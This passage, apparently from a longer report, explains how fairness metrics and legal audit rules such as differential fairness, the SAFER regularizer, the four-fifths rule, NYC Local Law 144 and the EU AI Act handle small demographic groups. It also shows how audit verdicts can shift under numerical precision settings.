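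That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the added records also trained the model, which could raise accuracy enough to outweigh the narrower margin. An organisation that collects records only for testing would not get that gain in accuracy. The researchers also couldn't separate training records from test records, so they measured accuracy partly on people whose records had trained the models.

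### Comparing ratios

Foulds and colleagues proposed differential fairness, which ignores group size. For every pair of cells and every possible decision, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ (rate in one cell)/(rate in the other) ≤ e^ε

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the logarithm of the largest ratio. If a model accepts 80% of a majority group and 10% of a minority, ε is ln 8, or 2.08, whatever the minority's size. The weighted gap falls from 0.175 when the minority is half the population to 0.007 when it is 1%.

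If the condition holds for every cell, it also holds for broader groups such as all women, even when there is a reversal, because a broader group's rate is a weighted average of its cells' rates. Foulds and colleagues relabel the kidney-stone data as university admissions by race and gender. In that example, ε is 1.51 across the four cells, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone.

They also define a version for cases where a factor such as department choice legitimately explains a difference between groups. This version applies the condition within each department. They claim that it also limits the university's overall ε, even when there is a reversal, but that holds only if the groups apply to the departments in the same proportions. In the earlier example, a model accepted 75% of each group's applicants to an easy programme and 20% to a hard one, so ε is zero within each programme.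 The groups' overall acceptance rates are 64% and 31%, so the overall ε is about 0.7.

Differential fairness has trouble with zero counts. If a model selects none of the six people in a cell and some people in another, the ratio is infinite. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding a small number α to the counts of selected and rejected people in each cell. The result then depends heavily on α. If the model selects 20% of a large comparison cell, the ratio for the cell of six is:

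| α | Estimated rate in the cell of six | Ratio | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 12 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.17% | 120 | 4.8 |

Morina and colleagues tested three ways of estimating ε on simulated data with six cells. One cell had 5% of the people and a 5% rate of positive outcomes. The largest had 55% of the people and a 95% rate, and the other four each had a 50% rate. The true ε was ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94.

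With 200 people, the small cell has about 10 members, and there is roughly a 60% chance that none has a positive outcome. With the α of 0.01 that Morina and colleagues used, the estimate of ε would then be about 6.9, which exaggerates the ratio fiftyfold. Even with 1,000 people, the cell would have no positive outcomes about 8% of the time.

All three methods approached the true value as the data grew. The Bayesian estimate had the lowest average squared error at every sample size, but its prior was equivalent to an α of one-third, more than 30 times the smoothing used in the other methods, so its lower error may be due to the heavier smoothing rather than the Bayesian method itself. When data were scarce, averaging over bootstrap samples was slightly worse than using the smoothed rates directly, because some resampled datasets contained nobody from the small cell.

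Zero counts probably also explain one of their results on the Adult data, an ε of 8.14 for false positive rates, which means one group's rate was about 3,400 times another's. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the lower one must have been below 0.03%. Morina and colleagues then reduced the ratio 400-fold by randomly changing some of the model's decisions, which raised its expected loss only from 0.1416 to 0.1423. Such a large reduction with so little added loss would make sense if most of the original disparity came from a few people in one small cell.

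Foulds and colleagues trained income models on the Adult data with each kind of penalty. The table shows the largest ratio between any two groups' rates, calculated both from predicted probabilities and from yes-or-no decisions:

| Training method | Accuracy | Ratio from probabilities | Ratio from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 83.9% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Size-weighted fairness | 83.5% | 3.8 | 6.3 |
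| Differential fairness | 81.1% | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Size weighting reduced the ratio less, but it also lowered accuracy less. Differential fairness nearly equalised the predicted probabilities but left a fivefold difference in the decisions. A model can give two groups similar average probabilities and still put many more people from one of them above the decision threshold.

### Counting only what noise can't explain

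A model trained to close every observed gap may lose accuracy correcting disparities that exist only in the training data, because much of the gap in small groups is noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this fairness overfitting.

The proposed remedy starts from the significant excess, which, as explained earlier, counts only the part of a gap beyond its margin of error. The confidence intervals come from the size-adaptive test. As a simpler illustration, suppose a group's observed selection rate is 50%, and the rate for everyone else is known to be 70%. With Wald intervals, the excess is:

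| People in group | 95% interval for the gap | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −44.5 to +4.5 points | 0 |
| 25 | −39.6 to −0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | −29.8 to −10.2 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,500 | −22.0 to −18.0 points | 18.0 points |

The excess depends on the number of people in a group, while the weighted gap depends on the group's share of the population. A group with 0.1% of a million records has 1,000 members, enough for an audit to detect a gap of this size, but its weighted gap would fall below a tolerance of 0.01.

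The training method, SAFER (Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer), adds a penalty based on this idea to the usual prediction loss. At each step, it does the following:

1. It replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve that rises steeply around the decision threshold, because the training algorithm can't use sudden jumps. Using the raw probabilities would be misleading. If one group's scores were all 49% and another's 51%, the average scores would differ by 2 points but the decisions by 100.
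2. It calculates a likelihood-ratio statistic for each subgroup's gap and uses it to work out how large a gap noise could explain.
3. It penalises only the part of the gap above that threshold. The threshold stays fixed during the step, so the model can't lower the penalty by making the gap look noisier.
4. It adds a very small penalty for every subgroup, including those below the threshold, to keep training from stalling near it.

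The researchers used test data to compare the log loss of methods that had at least halved the average excess in true positive rates. Lower log loss means more accurate probabilities. The plain penalty squares every observed gap. FAIRRET is an existing family of fairness penalties, and the comparison uses its better version on each dataset.

| Dataset | Subgroups in training | SAFER | Plain penalty | FAIRRET |
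|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 228 | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 35 | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| German Credit | 32 | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| Taiwan Credit (default) | 285 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.462 |
| ACS (health coverage) | 71 | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.524 |

Three older methods did much worse. One never reached the fairness target, and the other two reached it on at most two datasets each, with far higher log loss. The plain penalty also missed the target on COMPAS, with an average excess of 6.6 points against a limit of 6.5.

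SAFER had the lowest log loss on every dataset, but its lead on German Credit is within the margin of error. There was also almost nothing to fix on that dataset, because the unconstrained model averaged 0.3 significant gaps across 31 subgroups. The evaluation measure also favours SAFER, which trains on a close approximation of it.

The significance threshold's contribution is less clear. On German Credit, removing it under a moderately strong penalty raised the model's log loss to 0.69, about the same as giving everyone a 50% chance. Removing it made no difference on COMPAS, and on Adult it mattered only when the penalty was strong. Replacing the smoothed decisions with raw probabilities worsened the results on both COMPAS and Adult, so the advantage on those datasets seems to come more from targeting actual decisions than from ignoring noise.

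The best evidence of overfitting comes from a version of the simulation described earlier, in which 24 groups had a 15-point gap in true positive rates and 10 had none. The table compares versions with similar log loss. The middle columns show the average gap in groups with about six positive cases, and the last shows the excess in groups with about 200:

| Method | Log loss | Gap in training data | Gap in test data | Excess in larger groups |
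|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 0.356 | 18.5 points | 20.0 points | 7.4 points |
| Plain penalty | 0.466 | 9.5 points | 16.3 points | 4.3 points |
| SAFER without the threshold | 0.467 | 9.4 points | 17.2 points | 4.7 points |
| SAFER | 0.457 | 8.7 points | 12.9 points | 2.3 points |

The plain penalty roughly halved the smallest groups' gap in the training data but reduced it by less than a fifth on new data. SAFER reduced it by about a third on new data, so it overfitted less but still overfitted. The researchers call the evidence directional because results varied between the 10 runs and the differences in excess between the methods were not statistically significant. Every method also made the predictions much less accurate.

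### Whether the smallest groups lose protection

A group too small to produce a statistically significant result has an excess of zero, however badly the model treats it. SAFER then applies only its very small extra penalty, so it may do almost nothing to reduce a real disparity. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

Small groups may still benefit indirectly. In the simulation, SAFER reduced the gap in groups with about six positive cases, even though only about 11% of those gaps were significant before the penalty. The model didn't use group membership as an input, so changes that helped people in larger groups probably also helped similar people in small ones. A small group with a distinct problem would not get this benefit.

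Significant excess has the same incentive problem as the optimist's rule when used as an audit score. In the earlier example, an organisation could lower a group's excess from 18 points to zero by testing 16 people instead of 2,500. Averaging the excess across subgroups gives the organisation a second way to lower its score. If one of 10 subgroups has an excess of 18 points and the others have none, the average is 1.8 points. Adding 90 subgroups that are too small to show a significant gap lowers it to 0.18 without any change to the model. An auditor who uses the average should set the list of subgroups in advance and report how many of them were large enough to show a significant gap.

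## How audit rules and tools handle small groups

Most official audit rules are much simpler than these definitions. The best known is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies use to screen hiring procedures for adverse impact. A procedure has adverse impact if it disadvantages one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group.

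### A ratio with no allowance for group size

Suppose an employer selects 50% of the group with the highest selection rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a group of five passes if the employer selects two of its members (40%/50% = 0.8) but fails if the employer selects only one (20%/50% = 0.4), so a single decision can change the result.

The table shows how often an employer who gives every applicant the same chance would fail the rule for one group. It treats the highest-rate group as large enough for its rate to be exact:

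| People in group | Employer selects 50% | Employer selects 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 59% |
| 10 | 17% | 35% |
| 40 | 8% | 42% |
| 100 | 2% | 21% |
| 4,000 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The rule is least reliable for selective jobs, where even a fair employer will often select nobody from a small group. The failure rate rises as group size increases from 10 to 40 because a group of 10 needs only one selection to pass, while a group of 40 needs four.

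The rule also misses real disparities. If the true selection rates are 50% and 30%, the true ratio is 0.6, but a group of five would pass 47% of the time and a group of 40 would pass 12% of the time. In very large groups, the rule allows gaps that chance can't explain. An employer who selects 10% of 40,000 people and 8.5% of another 40,000 passes with a ratio of 0.85, although the gap is about seven standard errors.

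The four-fifths rule limits the ratio between two rates, so the largest gap it allows depends on the highest rate. That gap is 10 percentage points if the highest rate is 50%, but only 2 if it is 10%. Researchers sometimes confuse the ratio with a difference, as Ferrara and colleagues do when they describe the rule as a limit of 0.2 on the gap between two rates.

### What the Uniform Guidelines add

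The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the official text (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the differences are "based on small numbers and are not statistically significant", and a ratio above 0.8 may still count if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

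The ratio and the significance test often disagree, and courts have used both. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 16 of 25 white candidates and 3 of 8 Black candidates passed New Haven's exam for promotion to fire captain. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.59, far below four-fifths, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 99% of white police officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed a drug test, so the ratio was about 0.99. Over several years of tests the gap was statistically significant, and the appeals court accepted this as proof of a disparity.

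If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines let agencies consider results from a longer period, or from similar uses of the procedure elsewhere. This is a sensible way to get a larger sample, but combining years can create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single year. For example, an employer might select half of the applicants from each of two groups in one year and a tenth from each in the next. If 80% of group A's applicants applied in the first year and 80% of group B's in the second, group B's combined selection rate would be 0.43 times group A's. An agency can avoid this problem by treating each year as a stratum and using the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test.

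The Guidelines also deal with the incentive to avoid collecting data. If an employer has kept no records and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. None of the fairness definitions in the previous section includes an equivalent rule.

The Guidelines require records by sex and by race or ethnic group, but not for intersections of the two. An employer can therefore pass without calculating a rate for Black women, the omission that Crenshaw criticised.

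Agencies also usually don't examine the separate stages of a hiring process if the process as a whole passes. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B pass a test, and interviewers then accept 40% of the remaining candidates from group A and 80% of those from group B. Both groups have an overall selection rate of 32%, so the agencies would normally not examine the test. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that rejected candidates can still sue over such a test.

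In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024), Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim object to computer scientists adopting the rule as a standard of legal compliance. They point out that it isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination and is too crude to reliably identify which practices deserve scrutiny. They also worry about developers building the ratio into a model's training objective, because a developer can game such a target.

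### Enforcement in late 2026

The US government is trying to abandon much of this framework. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). Under disparate impact, the legal theory behind *Griggs*, an employer can be liable for a disparity it did not intend.

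In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. The Office interprets Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, as imposing liability for a disparity only when it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

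The opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. Private lawsuits and state-law claims also remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Kim and Olatunde Johnson have since defended the doctrine. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) summarises their argument that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works.

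The EEOC plans to rescind both the Guidelines and their record-keeping requirements. Both stay in force until it completes the process, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the agency had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw decades-old disparate-impact guidelines.

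The EEOC also voted in July to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. Companies with at least 100 employees have filed these reports since 1966, according to Greene (2026) in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*.

Ending record-keeping would probably hurt small groups most, because auditors often need several years of data to draw any conclusions about them. The statistical problems would remain even if courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view, because it still allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. It also requires plaintiffs to link a disparity to a specific practice, a requirement the Supreme Court imposed in 1989. This requirement often leads to smaller samples, because fewer candidates reach each later stage of a hiring process.

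### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires independent bias audits of automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. Auditors calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a category's selection rate divided by the highest category's rate. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but the law does not endorse that rule's 0.8 threshold, according to Holistic AI, a company that offers help with these audits.

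Like the max-min difference, a comparison with the highest category exaggerates disparities when groups are small. Suppose 560 applicants are divided equally among the 14 combinations of two sexes and seven racial categories, and a fair tool selects half of them at random. With 40 people in each combination, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 27 points on average. Rates of roughly 63% and 37% give an impact ratio a little under 0.6, so readers who apply the 0.8 threshold would conclude that the fair tool had failed.

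For tools that produce a score, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scored above the median for the whole sample. This avoids the tiny counts that occur when an employer selects few people, but it can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose scores are normally distributed in two groups, and the smaller group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the larger group is big enough to determine the median and the cut-off, the smaller group's impact ratio is 0.84 at the median but 0.69 if the employer interviews only the top tenth.

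### Why a percentage is the wrong cut-off

The final rule lets an auditor leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. In a set of 2,000 applicants, 2% is 40 people, and in a set of 200,000 it is 4,000. At a selection rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points for 40 people and 0.8 points for 4,000. The rule therefore lets an auditor omit a category of 3,900 people from the larger set, even though its rate is precise, but requires an impact ratio for a category of 40 in the smaller set. It wouldn't let an auditor omit any of the 14 combinations in the example above, because each has about 7% of the applicants.

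Groups defined by a combination of attributes are more likely to fall below the cut-off. A racial category with 3% of the applicants gets its own impact ratio. If it is half men and half women, each combination has 1.5% of the applicants and the auditor can omit both, even though each would contain 3,000 people in a set of 200,000.

Leaving out a category can also change everyone else's results, because the omitted category may have had the highest rate:

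| Category | Selected | Impact ratio, C included | Impact ratio, C omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| B | 405 of 900 (45%) | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| C | 21 of 30 (70%) | 1.00 | Not calculated |

Omitting category C is reasonable here, since 30 people make a poor reference group. But an auditor who sees the rates before deciding could keep or omit small categories depending on which result looks better.

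The city partly makes up for these omissions by requiring employers to publish the number of applicants in each omitted category and their selection or scoring rate, so readers can work out the missing ratio. Holistic AI suggests calculating every ratio and marking the unreliable ones with an asterisk. Its other suggestion, that a group should make up at least 5% to 10% of the sample, has the same fault as the 2% cut-off.

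A better cut-off would depend on the width of the confidence interval. At a selection rate of 50%, about 96 people are enough for a margin of 10 points either way, whether the pool contains 2,000 applicants or 200,000. For true positive rates, the cut-off has to apply to the number of people in the group who have the outcome, not the whole group.

### The EU's AI Act and software toolkits

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of people per group, so a provider could meet these requirements with only a handful of people in most intersectional groups.

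EU data protection law generally restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health, which is one reason European auditors have so little data. Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, providers may use this information when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must secure the information and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Having to delete it makes it harder to build up a larger sample over several years, the approach suggested in the US Guidelines.

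Software toolkits leave most decisions about small groups to the user. Ferrara and colleagues observe that auditors usually report metrics from packages such as Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, as single values and compare them with a fixed threshold. Fairlearn has offered bootstrap intervals since version 0.10, but users have to request them. These intervals are a poor safeguard for the smallest groups, as the Adult data showed.

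### When the same audit gives a different verdict

Auditors normally assume that the same model, tested on the same records, will always get the same verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (November 2026) tested this by changing only the numerical settings the models ran under. The four tasks used Californian records on income, employment and mortgages, and hospital records of diabetes patients. The models were a logistic regression, a small neural network, a set of decision trees, and two language models with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters.

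Some runs changed only how the hardware rounded numbers during calculations. Others used the low-precision settings that companies often choose to make models cheaper to run, which can also round the model's stored weights. The researchers kept the decision thresholds and audit code fixed. One of their checks was whether the largest gap between groups was at most 5 percentage points.

The audit included a group only if it had at least 100 test records. For error rates, the group also needed at least 30 records with the outcome and 30 without. These minimums are stricter than many in the literature, but still low for a 5-point limit. With 30 positive cases, one changed decision moves the true positive rate by 3.3 points. If a model's true positive rate were 50% for everyone, the measured rate for a group with 30 positive cases would differ from that of a very large group by more than 5 points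 about 58% of the time.

Rounding alone had little effect. On one graphics processor, it changed 41 of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions, and it changed no verdict in the main tests. The low-precision settings changed up to 4.1% of the decisions on a task. As reported earlier, they also changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point limit, but none of the other 43.

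The interval may not be responsible for that result, since the 17 verdicts closest to the limit also include all six changes. The pattern also did not hold when the researchers tried a different decision threshold, where a gap with an interval of 6.5 to 8.1 points passed under a low-precision setting. For the larger language model, they decided in advance how to split the verdicts, and found changes in 2 of the 5 verdicts whose interval contained the limit and none of the other 15.

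Both of those changes came from one comparison of men and women in the employment data. Under full precision, the model selected 45% of people and the gap in selection rates was 5.7 points, so it failed. Under an 8-bit setting, it selected 54% and the gap was 4.2 points, so it passed. When the researchers made the 8-bit version select as many people as the original, the gap rose to 5.4 points and the model failed again. The 8-bit version therefore seems to have passed because it selected more people, rather than because it was fairer.

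Small counts made some results especially fragile. For the non-language models, changing a single decision would move 30 of the 90 statistics by more than 0.1 percentage points, and four verdicts were one decision away from changing. The researchers recommend that an audit's tolerance for variation depend on the number of people each statistic covers. No numerical setting changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule, but the minimum sizes excluded groups of five or ten, so this result provides little evidence about groups that small.

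A company that knows its verdict depends on numerical settings could choose settings that let it pass. To prevent this, the researchers propose that the auditor declare the permitted settings, the groups and the tests before scoring anyone. The auditor would then report the range of each statistic across those settings, separately from its confidence interval. Retraining the neural network with a new random seed changed 6 of its 60 verdicts, so a retrained model needs a new audit even if only the seed has changed.
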